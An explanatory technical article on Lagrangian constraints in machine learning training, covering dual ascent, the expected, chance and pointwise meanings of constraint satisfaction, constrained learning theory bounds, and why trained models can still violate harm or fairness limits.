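# Lagrangian constraints in training: what they guarantee about a model's behaviour

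## What does a Lagrangian-constrained objective ask of a model?

Constrained learning means training a model to do one thing well while keeping another measured quantity within a stated limit. For example, a company may want its chat model to be as helpful as possible, with at most 1% of its answers harmful. In other cases, the limit may apply to a classifier's error rate on a minority group or the memory a network uses on a phone. The usual tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it runs.

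Such a model starts as a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains that network further for a narrower purpose. One common kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, outlines in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

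A distribution assigns a probability to every possible prompt, and the training distribution is the one the developer draws training prompts from. The training sample is the finite list of prompts actually drawn. An expectation, written E, is the average over the whole distribution, with each prompt weighted by its probability.

### From a fixed penalty to a multiplier

For a prompt x and an answer y, let ℓ(x, y) be a loss that is low when the answer is helpful, and let h(x, y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The average of h is then the share of harmful answers, and the company's problem is:

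minimise E[ℓ(x, y)] subject to E[h(x, y)] ≤ 0.01

A model is feasible if it meets the limit and infeasible if it doesn't, however helpful it is. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form, which allows any number of limits, each on its own distribution.

The older habit is to fold the requirement into the loss:

minimise E[ℓ(x, y)] + w · E[h(x, y)]

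Here w is a number that the developer picks before training. The 1% no longer appears in the problem, and the harm rate is whatever results from training with that w. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The developer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and keep adjusting the fine until the car meets it.

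The Lagrangian turns that adjustable fine into mathematics:

L(model, λ) = E[ℓ(x, y)] + λ · (E[h(x, y)] − 0.01), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ replaces w, and the objective includes the limit again. For each model, λ is chosen to make L as large as possible. If the model is infeasible, the bracket is positive and L grows without bound as λ grows. If the model is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the largest value of the penalty term is zero and only the loss remains. Minimising this largest value of L over models is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. The dual problem reverses the order, first minimising L over models for each λ and then maximising the result over λ. The two orders can give different values, and the difference is the duality gap.

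Dual ascent is the training loop that solves the dual problem. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) sets out a version in which the multiplier starts at zero. Each round fits a model that minimises L for the current multiplier, measures how far that model overshoots the limit, and adds the overshoot times a step size to the multiplier. If the result is negative, the algorithm sets the multiplier to zero.

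An example with invented numbers shows how the harm rate and the multiplier move. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 1 per cent, and the most helpful model with a harm rate of H per cent has a loss of (5 − H)²/4. Without a penalty, training would settle at H = 5, where the loss is zero. With a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is (5 − H)²/4 + λ(H − 1), which is lowest at H = 5 − 2λ. The step size is 0.6.

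| Round | Multiplier at the start | Harmful answers | Over (+) or under (−) the limit | Multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | +4 | 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.2% | −0.8 | 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.16% | +0.16 | 1.92 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 2.016 |

In round 1 the objective doesn't penalize harm and the model's harm rate is far over the limit, so the multiplier rises sharply. In round 2 the model is safer than the company required, with a loss of 5.76 when a loss of 4 would have been enough. The multiplier then falls, and the harm rate in round 3 is slightly over the limit. Further rounds converge on a multiplier of 2 and a harm rate of exactly 1%, but a developer who stopped after round 3 would have an infeasible model. For large networks, training alternates small steps on the model with small steps on the multiplier instead of fitting the model to completion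 in every round, but the logic is the same.

A fixed weight of 2 would have given the same answer in this toy problem. The difficulty is knowing to use 2, because a weight of 1 gives 3% harmful answers and a weight of 2.4 gives 0.2%. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that a fixed weight and a constraint give the same answer in general when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the developer knows the right weight. Neither condition is usually met when developers train neural networks.

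If a problem is not convex, there may be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. But every penalty weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which violates the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which makes cos x as large as possible. Using an adjustable multiplier λ does not automatically solve this problem, because for any fixed λ the Lagrangian has the same shape as the penalised loss. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, but only with a damped rule for updating the multiplier, because the plain rule fails to converge.

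The main practical argument for the multiplier is that it is easier to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried the same grid of 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty weight came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Accuracy was 84% at the target and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a weight that works. But testing each weight takes a full training run, and they needed seven runs to find one in another example, where half of a network's parameters had to be removed.

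An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. In *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints*, Fioretto, Mak and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the state of electricity grids, subject to the grids' physical laws and operating limits. On the largest test grid, the average error in predicted voltage was 28% with no constraint terms, 3.1% with every multiplier fixed at 1, and 0.06% with multipliers adjusted during training. The fixed value of 1 was arbitrary, so this is evidence that adjusting the multipliers helps, but it doesn't show that adjusting them beats the best fixed value.

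For guarantees, the more important advantage of a limit over a penalty weight is that a developer can check it later. A model either meets a 1% limit or it doesn't, and relaxing the limit to 2% is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Chamon and colleagues point out a similar problem in learning theory, whose classical results bound the error in the loss and the penalty together, not in the requirement alone. Still, as Ramirez and colleagues accept, a weight describes a preference better than a limit does when the preference has no natural threshold.

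One formula often combines a fixed penalty with a constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard problem for language models as maximising the expected reward, minus a weight β times the model's drift from its starting point, subject to an expected cost no higher than a threshold τ. The cost comes from a cost model trained on human labels to score how harmful an answer is. The drift term is a fixed penalty because the developer sets β by hand, whereas harm has a limit and a multiplier. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this treatment of harm to chat models.

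### Five meanings of "satisfied"

Suppose that training has ended and the log shows a harm rate just under 1%. The company announces that its model satisfies the constraint. Write p(x) for the probability that the model's answer to prompt x is harmful. The announcement could mean any of five things:

1. On average over the training sample: the mean of p(x) across the prompts in the sample is at most 1%.
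2. On average over the training distribution: E[p(x)] is at most 1%. This is an expected constraint.
3. On all but a small fraction of cases: p(x) exceeds 1% for no more than, say, one prompt in a thousand from the training distribution. This is a chance constraint.
4. On almost every input from the training distribution: p(x) is at most 1% for every prompt outside a set of probability zero. This is a pointwise constraint.
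5. On any input whatever: p(x) is at most 1% for every string that a user could type.

The log supports only the statement about the training sample. Nobody can compute the average over the training distribution, because only draws from it are available. Training has also selected this model for doing well on these prompts, so its harm rate on them tends to be lower than on fresh ones. Theory can provide a bound that holds with a stated probability. For example, with 95% probability over the random choice of sample, the harm rate on the whole distribution is no more than 1% plus an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Imposing the limit on each training example separately, as Fioretto and colleagues did, is stricter than imposing it on their average, but it still constrains only the sample.

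More data does not close the gap between a limit on the average and a limit on individual cases. For example, one chat model might give a harmful answer 1% of the time whatever the prompt, while another is harmless on 99% of prompts and always harmful on the remaining 1%, which are questions about drug doses. Both have an expected harm of 1%, so both satisfy the expected constraint. Only the first satisfies the pointwise constraint. The second also fails the chance constraint, because it exceeds the harm threshold on 1% of prompts and the limit was 0.1%.

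*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constraint on the expectation provides no guarantee about how often violations occur or how large they are at individual points. The problem is worse when there are several requirements. Suppose a model has a 1% limit on harmful answers and another 1% limit on leaks of private data. In English, 2% of its answers are harmful and none leak data, while in Spanish, 2% leak data and none are harmful. If the two languages are equally common, the model meets both limits on average but breaks one of them in each language.

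Damage can vary widely between episodes when only its expected value is constrained. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to act five times and stop, so damage is 5 in every episode. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, it is optimal to act with probability 5/6 at each step and otherwise stop. Under that policy, one episode in six has no damage, and about 13% have more than ten units.

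The running example can hide this distinction because its harm score is either 0 or 1. The average over answers is then the fraction of harmful answers, so the expected constraint is already a chance constraint on single answers. The two constraints differ when harm has degrees, as it does with the scores of a cost model, or when the cases that matter are prompts, users or whole conversations. Even then, a limit on the expectation can imply a limit on the probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe event is at most the expected number of such events. If a model averages 0.01 harmful answers per conversation, then at most 1% of conversations contain one. The converse fails, because if 1% of conversations contain fifty harmful answers each and the rest contain none,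 the average is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

Constraints on expected cost are popular largely because they are convenient. As Wachi and colleagues explain, an expected cost has the same structure as an expected reward, so a weighted sum of the two is another reward, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise it. A chance constraint over a whole sequence of steps lacks this structure, and most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

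Even a pointwise constraint depends on the training distribution. It covers every prompt that the distribution can produce, however rare, but no others. If the company trained only on English questions from customers, a pointwise constraint would not limit the model's answers to questions in Zulu. Boero and colleagues contrast their approach with robust optimisation, which needs no distribution but requires the designer to specify a set of possible conditions, all of which must satisfy the limit.

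Users' prompts come from a deployment distribution, which may differ from the training distribution. Only a limit that holds on every input applies to every deployment distribution without further argument, and a finite sample of prompts cannot establish such a limit by itself. To assess a training method, we therefore need to know which of the five statements it establishes, for which distribution, and with what confidence.

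## What does constrained learning theory prove?

Constrained learning theory proves that, under its assumptions and with a stated probability over the draw of the training sample, the dual problem has a solution whose harm rate, averaged over the training distribution, exceeds the limit by at most a sampling error. The value of the dual problem is also close to the lowest loss that any feasible model can reach.

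*The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) bounded the error for convex losses. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) defined what it means to learn under a requirement. In 2021, Chamon and colleagues extended the theory to non-convex losses, such as the share of wrong answers.

### Probably and approximately feasible

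Classical learning theory gives conditions under which a finite sample is enough to find a good model. A class of models, such as all those one network can become as its weights change, is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some procedure can get within any chosen error ε of the lowest expected loss in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, given a large enough sample. The δ allows for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative.

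This definition takes no account of limits, so Chamon and Ribeiro defined probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning, which adds a second condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model must be:

- approximately optimal, with an expected loss within ε of the best that any feasible model achieves
- approximately feasible, with each constrained quantity at most ε above its limit in expectation

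An approximately feasible model can still violate the constraint. If the limit on harmful answers is 1% and ε is 0.1 percentage points, a model with a true harm rate of 1.08% counts as approximately feasible.

A weaker notion, near-PACC learning, allows a further fixed error ε₀ in the loss, which no amount of data removes, to cover cases where the network can't represent the ideal model. The feasibility condition has no such allowance. A poor network may therefore make the company's model less helpful, but more data still brings the harm rate as close to the limit as the company wants.

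### Why not impose the limit on the sample?

The obvious procedure is to minimise the average loss on the sample while keeping the average harm on the sample to at most 1%. Chamon and Ribeiro stated a theorem that this works for every PAC-learnable class. Chamon and colleagues later gave a counterexample with only two models.

Each model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The better model has weights (1, 1) and an expected loss of 1/16, while the worse one has weights (1, 0) and an expected loss of 1/8. The constraints are θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1 in expectation. Both models meet them, so the true optimum is 1/16.

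The data also contain a random number τ, drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. Its expectation is zero, so it drops out of the true constraints. Its average over a sample, written τ̄, is almost never exactly zero, and the sample constraints are

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁

For the better model, the two constraints reduce to τ̄ ≤ 0 and τ̄ ≥ 0, so it violates one of them unless τ̄ is exactly zero. The worse model always satisfies both. Training on the sample therefore gives a loss of 1/8 with probability one, which is twice the true optimum, and a larger sample doesn't help.

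The example depends on the better model sitting exactly on both limits and on both constraints using the same draws of τ. If each constraint had its own independent draws, the better model would satisfy both sampled constraints about a quarter of the time.

It is also a failure of helpfulness, not safety, since the trained model meets both true constraints. The feasibility half of the 2020 theorem still holds. If sample averages are close to expectations for every model in the class, any model that meets the limit on the sample nearly meets it on the distribution. The proof fails for the loss because it does not cover the case where the best feasible model fails the limit on the sample.

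Chamon and colleagues consider relaxing the sample limits by an estimate of the sampling error. This keeps the best feasible model among the candidates, but it also admits models that break the true limit and have a lower loss. Tight estimates of the error are rarely available. With neural networks, even finding a model that meets the sample limits can be computationally hard.

### The main theorem

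Their alternative is to solve the dual problem on the sample, with sample averages in place of the expectations in the Lagrangian. Their main result, Theorem 1, gives two bounds that hold together with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ:

|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄)

E[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ for every constraint i

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P* | the lowest expected loss of any feasible model in the class |
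| D̂* | the value of the dual problem on the sample |
| m | the number of constraints |
| δ | the failure probability allowed for each sampling estimate |
| ℓᵢ and cᵢ | the constrained quantity and its limit, such as harm and 0.01 |
| f | some model that minimises the sample Lagrangian at the best multipliers |
| M | the most that a loss can change per unit of change in the model's output |
| ν | the average error with which the network can imitate any blend of models in its class |
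| ζᵢ | a bound on the gap between sample average and expectation for ℓᵢ, for all models in the class at once |
| ζ̄ | the largest of the ζᵢ, including the one for the main loss |
| Δ | the largest sum of optimal multipliers in three versions of the dual problem |

With one constraint and δ = 0.01, the bounds hold with probability at least 95%. The constraint bound contains neither ν nor Δ, so only the sampling error loosens it.

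The theorem assumes that all losses lie between 0 and some number B, and that they don't jump when the model's output changes slightly. The network must be rich enough for ν to be small. Sample averages must also converge to expectations uniformly, meaning for every model in the class at once. Convergence for one model fixed in advance isn't enough, because the model that training produces depends on the sample.

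Slater's condition is the assumption that some model meets every limit with a margin. Here the margin must be at least Mν + ξ on the distribution and ξ on the sample, for some positive ξ. A single limit on harm is easy to meet with such a margin, since a model that refuses every request does almost no harm. The condition is harder to satisfy when limits conflict, for instance when the company also caps the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

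The margin ξ matters because it controls the multipliers, with Δ at most B/ξ. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.005, Δ could be as large as 200. With a sampling error of 0.015, the value bound is then about 201 × 0.015, or 3, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. The real multipliers may be much smaller, but the developer doesn't know them in advance, and Chamon and Ribeiro concede that the standard estimates are often too loose to be informative.

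The two-model counterexample violates Slater's condition because both models have θ₁ = 1, which puts them exactly at the first limit. The counterexample shows that sample constraints can fail, but the theorem does not show that the dual problem would do better there.

Requirements that must hold exactly also can't be met with a margin. For example, a company might want its model to refuse the same share of requests in every language. Writing the equality as two inequalities doesn't help, because no model can satisfy both with a margin. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, extended the theory to this case by assuming instead that models in the class can miss the targets slightly in every direction.

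### Three sources of error

The proof goes from the true constrained problem to the sample dual in three steps, each with its own gap. To illustrate all three, suppose that a class contains only a cautious model, with no harmful answers and a loss of 6, and a bold model, with 3% harmful answers and a loss of 0. The limit on harmful answers is 1%.

Only the cautious model is feasible, so P* is 6. With harm counted in percentage points, the Lagrangian is 6 − λ for the cautious model and 2λ for the bold one. The smaller of the two is largest at λ = 2, where both equal 4, so the duality gap is 6 − 4 = 2.

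Now add a model that answers like the cautious one on two thirds of prompts and like the bold one on the rest. If the split is representative, the new model has a harm rate of 1% and a loss of 4. It is feasible, so P* falls to 4 and the duality gap disappears.

Chamon and colleagues apply the same idea to the general case. They enlarge the class of models to a convex space of functions, which contains all blends of the original models. For losses that are not convex, they require the space to be decomposable, meaning that using one of its functions on some inputs and another on the rest gives a function that is also in the space. Lyapunov's convexity theorem then guarantees a split of the inputs that gives the right average for every loss at once.

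The achievable combinations of loss and harm therefore form a convex set. A straight line touches this set at the best feasible point, and the slope of the line is the multiplier. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line, which would mean an infinite multiplier. The duality gap in this enlarged space is zero.

Lyapunov's theorem requires a non-atomic distribution, in which no single input has positive probability. Barthakur and Chamon point out that any distribution with a density qualifies, which suits continuous measurements. Text doesn't qualify, because prompts are finite strings and a prompt such as "hello" has positive probability. When every prompt has only a tiny share of the probability, a split can probably come close to the right averages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

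The theorem's other condition is more promising for language models. If all the losses are convex in the model's output, the theorem doesn't need the non-atomic requirement. When that output is the list of probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, the expected harm on a prompt is the sum of each answer's probability times its harm, which is linear in the probabilities and therefore convex. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, is also convex, but the developer has to keep probabilities away from zero so that it stays bounded. In the example, the company could toss a weighted coin for each request instead of splitting the prompts. The problem is still non-convex in the network's weights, so optimisation is as hard as before.

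The approximation gap arises because the network can only approximate the ideal blend with a finite set of weights. The proof tightens each limit by Mν, solves the problem in the space of functions, and then picks the network closest to the solution. That network's harm differs from the solution's by at most Mν, so it still meets the original limit. Tightening the limit raises the loss, and the multiplier is the rate at which it rises. In the example, lowering the limit from 1% to 0.9% changes the best blend to 70% cautious and 30% bold and raises the loss from 4 to 4.2. This increase of 0.2 is the multiplier, 2, times the 0.1 percentage point change in the limit. Adding the approximation error in the loss itself gives a total gap of at most (1 + Δ)Mν.

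Nobody knows ν for a large language model. A large enough network can in principle make ν arbitrarily small, but ν is fixed for any given network. If M is 1 and the limit is 1%, Slater's condition already requires ν to be below 0.01.

The last gap comes from replacing expectations with sample averages. Each average may be off by up to ζ̄, and the multipliers scale the errors in the constraints, so the Lagrangian may be off by up to (1 + Δ)ζ̄. If the proof made this replacement while still working in the full space of functions, it would need uniform convergence over that whole space, which generally fails.

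### What the constraint bound leaves open

The constraint bound applies only to the average over the distribution that supplied the sample, not to particular prompts or a different deployment distribution. A developer can bound the average for separate groups of prompts by giving each constraint its own distribution. For example, the company could set a 1% limit for medical questions and another for prompts in Welsh. The theorem would then bound the average harm within each group, provided each sample is large enough.

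The theorem also guarantees only that *some* minimiser of the Lagrangian is feasible. In the example with two models, both minimise the Lagrangian at λ = 2, but only the cautious model is feasible. The bold one has three times the permitted harm, and training could still return it without contradicting the theorem.

Even a feasible minimiser is not always a good model. The value bound applies to D̂*, a value of the Lagrangian that includes the penalty term. The cautious model's loss is 6, while the dual value is 4. Adding the blend to the class closes the duality gap, but the cautious model is still a feasible minimiser with the higher loss.

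With two or more constraints, a feasible minimiser of the Lagrangian may not even exist. Chamon and colleagues argue by contradiction that one must exist, because if every minimiser violated a constraint, the multipliers could not be optimal. This argument holds for a single constraint, but with several, different minimisers can violate different constraints, so the multipliers can be optimal even if every minimiser violates at least one.

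Suppose harmful answers and data leaks each have a limit of 1%. A harmful model has 1.8% harmful answers and no leaks, a leaky model has 1.8% leaks and no harmful answers, and both have a loss of 0. A balanced model has 0.9% of each and a loss of 0.01. The best multipliers are both zero, because raising either or both makes the Lagrangian negative for the harmful model or the leaky model. At those multipliers, only the harmful and leaky models minimise the Lagrangian, and each exceeds one of the limits.

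The balanced model is feasible and misses the minimum by only 0.01. The other steps of the proof support the weaker claim that, on the true distribution, some feasible model comes within (1 + Δ)Mν of minimising the Lagrangian. But a developer with several constraints can't assume that an exact minimiser will satisfy them all.

### How many prompts would a 1% limit need?

The size of ζ decides whether the constraint bound is useful. Chamon and colleagues give two standard formulas for it. One uses the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well the losses of models in the class can line up with random plus and minus signs on N examples:

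ζ = 2BR + B√(log(1/δ) / (2N))

The term with R is the price of choosing the model after seeing the data. Leaving it out gives the most favourable case, in which the developer fixed the model before drawing the sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the remaining term is:

| Prompts | Slack in the constraint bound |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 percentage points |
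| 100,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 2.3 million | 0.1 percentage points |

With 10,000 prompts the slack is 1.5%, which is larger than the 1% limit, so the theorem would allow a true harm rate of up to 2.5%. The company couldn't compensate by training to a stricter limit, because that limit would have to be 1% minus 1.5%, which is negative. With 2.3 million prompts it could train to a limit of 0.9% and, if the complexity term were zero, claim a true harm rate of at most 1% over the distribution.

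Limits for separate groups require more data. If 2% of 10,000 prompts are in Welsh, the Welsh constraint is estimated from 200 prompts, and its slack is more than ten times the limit.

This formula tends to overstate the error for rare harms, because it allows for any loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed model with a harm rate near 1%, the standard error on 10,000 fresh prompts is only about 0.1 percentage points. But that figure doesn't apply to the prompts used in training.

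Overshoots do occur in practice. Chamon and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They required the predicted rate for each racial group to be at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, the rate for African-Americans was 1.5 points above the overall rate, compared with almost 14 points without the constraint. Sampling error may not fully explain the excess, because training used a smooth approximation of the constraint.

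The complexity term is a much bigger obstacle for large networks. The other formula for ζ uses the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of high and low losses:

ζ = B√((1/N) · [1 + log(4(2N)ᵈ / δ)])

For common network designs, d is at least on the order of the number of weights. If d is one billion, which is modest for a current language model, then ζ is about 1,000 with 10,000 prompts. A harm rate can't exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The developer would need about 25 billion labelled prompts to bring ζ below 1, and about 340 trillion to reduce the slack to one percentage point. Training only a small add-on to the network lowers these numbers, but with a VC dimension of one million the developer would still need about 17 million labelled prompts to bring ζ below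 1.

Rademacher complexity depends on the data and can give a much tighter bound than the VC dimension, but the bound is still uninformative for a network that can memorise its sample. If the class contains a model for every pattern of harmful and harmless answers on the sampled prompts, R is 1/2 and the term 2BR alone equals the full range of the loss.

These calculations show that worst-case bounds over the whole class provide no evidence about whether large models satisfy their constraints on new prompts. The theorem holds for any valid value of ζ, so a tighter bound for a particular network and training method would give a tighter guarantee.

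### Setting the multiplier on separate data

Developers can avoid much of the complexity term by using separate data for the constraint. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed fitting the model to a training set for the current multipliers, and using an independent validation set to measure the violations and adjust the multipliers. For the same reason, developers already use validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate.

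The model depends on the validation set only through the multipliers, and there is just one of those per constraint. In the version that is easiest to analyse, Cotter and colleagues restrict the multipliers to a finite grid. Each grid point leads to one model, which the training set determines. The validation set then has to be accurate only for a finite list of models that were settled without it. For m constraints and N validation examples, the gap between validation average and expectation is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

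B√([m log(10B′/ε) + log(2m/δ)] / (2N))

Here B is the range of the constrained quantities, B′ is the largest absolute value of any loss, and ε is the accuracy of the optimisation. The formula doesn't include the size of the network. With one constraint, losses of size at most 1, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 validation prompts, the slack is 2.7 percentage points. That is still too much for a 1% limit, but it is far less than the 1,000 or so that the VC formula gave for the same number of prompts.

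The guarantee covers a random mixture of the models produced during training, so the company would have to draw a model at random for each request. It also assumes either a procedure that nearly minimises every Lagrangian or losses that are strongly convex in the weights, and neither assumption is realistic for deep networks.

Model complexity also matters elsewhere in the argument. The bound ensures that violations on new data are close to those on the validation set. To prove that the validation violations will be small, Cotter and colleagues need the training-set error to be small compared with the margin in Slater's condition, which is again not achievable for a large network. This matters less in practice, because the developer can check the validation violation when training ends.

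Cotter and colleagues tested simpler algorithms, which have no guarantee, on four classification tasks with fairness or accuracy constraints. The ordinary method used all the data for both the model and the multipliers, while the split method used half for each. The table gives one algorithm's results on test data, averaged over 100 runs. "Violation" is the largest violation of any constraint, in percentage points, and a negative number means the model met every constraint.

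| Task | Violation, ordinary | Violation, split | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income above $50,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

On three of the tasks, the split method greatly reduced or removed the violation but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The ordinary method met every limit on its training data in those three tasks but broke at least one on the test data. In a separate experiment with simulated data, the advantage of splitting grew with the size of the network. This fits the theory, although the largest network had only 100 hidden units.

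Splitting the data made almost no difference when matching business listings, a task with 19 constraints, including a minimum recall for each of 16 countries. The split method still exceeded a limit by 4 percentage points on its own validation data. Independent data make it possible to measure a violation more reliably, but the optimiser still has to remove it.

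## Does the model that training returns satisfy the constraint?

The model that training returns may not satisfy the constraint. Dual ascent searches for the best multiplier, and it can find that multiplier while the models it fits along the way keep violating the constraint. This can happen even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

Suppose the limit on harm is 0.1 and only three models are available:

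| Model | Loss | Harm | Lagrangian | Lagrangian at λ = 10/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2λ | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1λ | 0.67 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

C is the correct solution because it meets the limit and has a lower loss than B. But C has a lower Lagrangian than A only if the multiplier is above 4, and a lower Lagrangian than B only if the multiplier is below 2, so minimizing the Lagrangian never selects C. The optimal multiplier for the dual problem is 10/3, where A and B both have a Lagrangian of 2/3.

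With a step size of 1, dual ascent fits A for the first 17 rounds, while the multiplier climbs from 0 to 3.4. It then fits B, which lowers the multiplier to 3.3, and A, which raises it to 3.5. From there, training repeats the sequence B, B, A forever. A smaller step size shrinks the multiplier's swings, but the harm still jumps between 0 and 0.3. A company that stops at an arbitrary late round has a one in three chance of ending up with A, which does three times the permitted harm.

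Running A one third of the time and B the rest gives an average harm of exactly 0.1 and an average loss of 2/3, which is lower than C's, but A still breaks the limit whenever it runs.

### The multiplier can settle while the model does not

Primal recovery, the problem of getting a good model from a solved dual problem, is what Chamon and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of duality. Their theorem on dual ascent shows that the Lagrangian in the last round is close to the true optimum, but not that the last model is near-optimal or even approximately feasible. In the example, the Lagrangian in the late rounds that fit A is 0.66, almost exactly the dual optimum, although A's harm is 0.3. A feasible minimiser exists, as in Theorem 1 of the previous section, but it is B, and the algorithm does not favour B over A.

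Sometimes every multiplier leads to an infeasible model. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) treats training as a game in which one player picks the model to minimise the Lagrangian and the other picks the multipliers to maximise it. In its example, the possible models fill a rectangle and the feasible ones form a triangle inside it. The loss curves so that the Lagrangian is always lowest at a corner of the rectangle, and all the corners are infeasible. The players never settle, because for any pair of choices at least one player can do better by switching.

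Elenter and colleagues observed this kind of oscillation when they trained a small network on the COMPAS data. Each constraint limited how much the predictions could change, on average, when a defendant's recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy levelled off, the network violated each constraint, with one exception, in 30 to 45% of iterations, and it violated at least one constraint in 85% of them. A developer who stopped at one of these iterations at random would have had about a 15% chance of getting a network that satisfied every constraint.

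These percentages count violations without measuring their size. In a separate comparison, Elenter and colleagues found that the final network satisfied the constraints about as well as a network drawn at random from earlier rounds, so violations can be frequent but small.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that an agent violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if it reacts too strongly. One remedy, taken from control engineering, is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) update, which reduces oscillation and overshoot by making the multiplier depend on the current violation and its rate of change as well as on the accumulated total.

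A falling multiplier is weak evidence that the problem is solved. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method to a language model. Within 20 training steps, the multiplier rose while the average cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. This is the expected behaviour, but the multiplier also falls in two of every three rounds in the example with three models, where training never settles.

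### Why richer models violate less

Elenter and colleagues prove that the violation is small if the network is flexible enough. Their bound applies to every model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, whereas Theorem 1 applies only to some such model. For each constraint, the violation is at most

M[1 + κ₁κ₀(1 + Δ)] · √(2m(Mν/μ₀)(1 + Λ))

The symbols m, M and ν play the same roles as in Theorem 1. The others are:

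| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ₀ | the minimum curvature of the main loss |
| κ₀ | how fast the slopes of the losses can change, divided by μ₀ |
| κ₁ | M divided by a measure of how independent the constraints are |
| Λ | the sum of the best multipliers for the network |
| Δ | the larger of Λ and the same sum for the ideal functions |

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The losses are convex and smooth in the model's output, and the main loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.
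- Some function satisfies every constraint with a margin, and does so more comfortably than any of the Lagrangian minimisers.
- The network can approximate every function in the ideal class to within ν.
- No constraint is redundant at the ideal solution.

Strong convexity matters because it gives each multiplier a single minimiser in the ideal class, and a small change in the multiplier moves that minimiser only slightly. At the best multiplier, the minimiser is the solution of the constrained problem, so it is feasible.

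A network differs slightly from this ideal in its best multiplier and in its minimiser at any given multiplier. Both differences shrink as ν shrinks, so a richer network violates the constraint less.

A rich set of models isn't enough on its own. Suppose the company adds every blend of A and B to the three models. At a multiplier of 10/3, A, B and all their blends have a Lagrangian of 2/3, so training could still return A. The loss also needs curvature. The loss in the first section's worked example, (5 − H)²/4, has it, and training there converged to a harm rate of exactly 1%. For a language model, the expected reward is a plain average over answers and has no curvature, so the curvature comes from the penalty on drift from the starting model.

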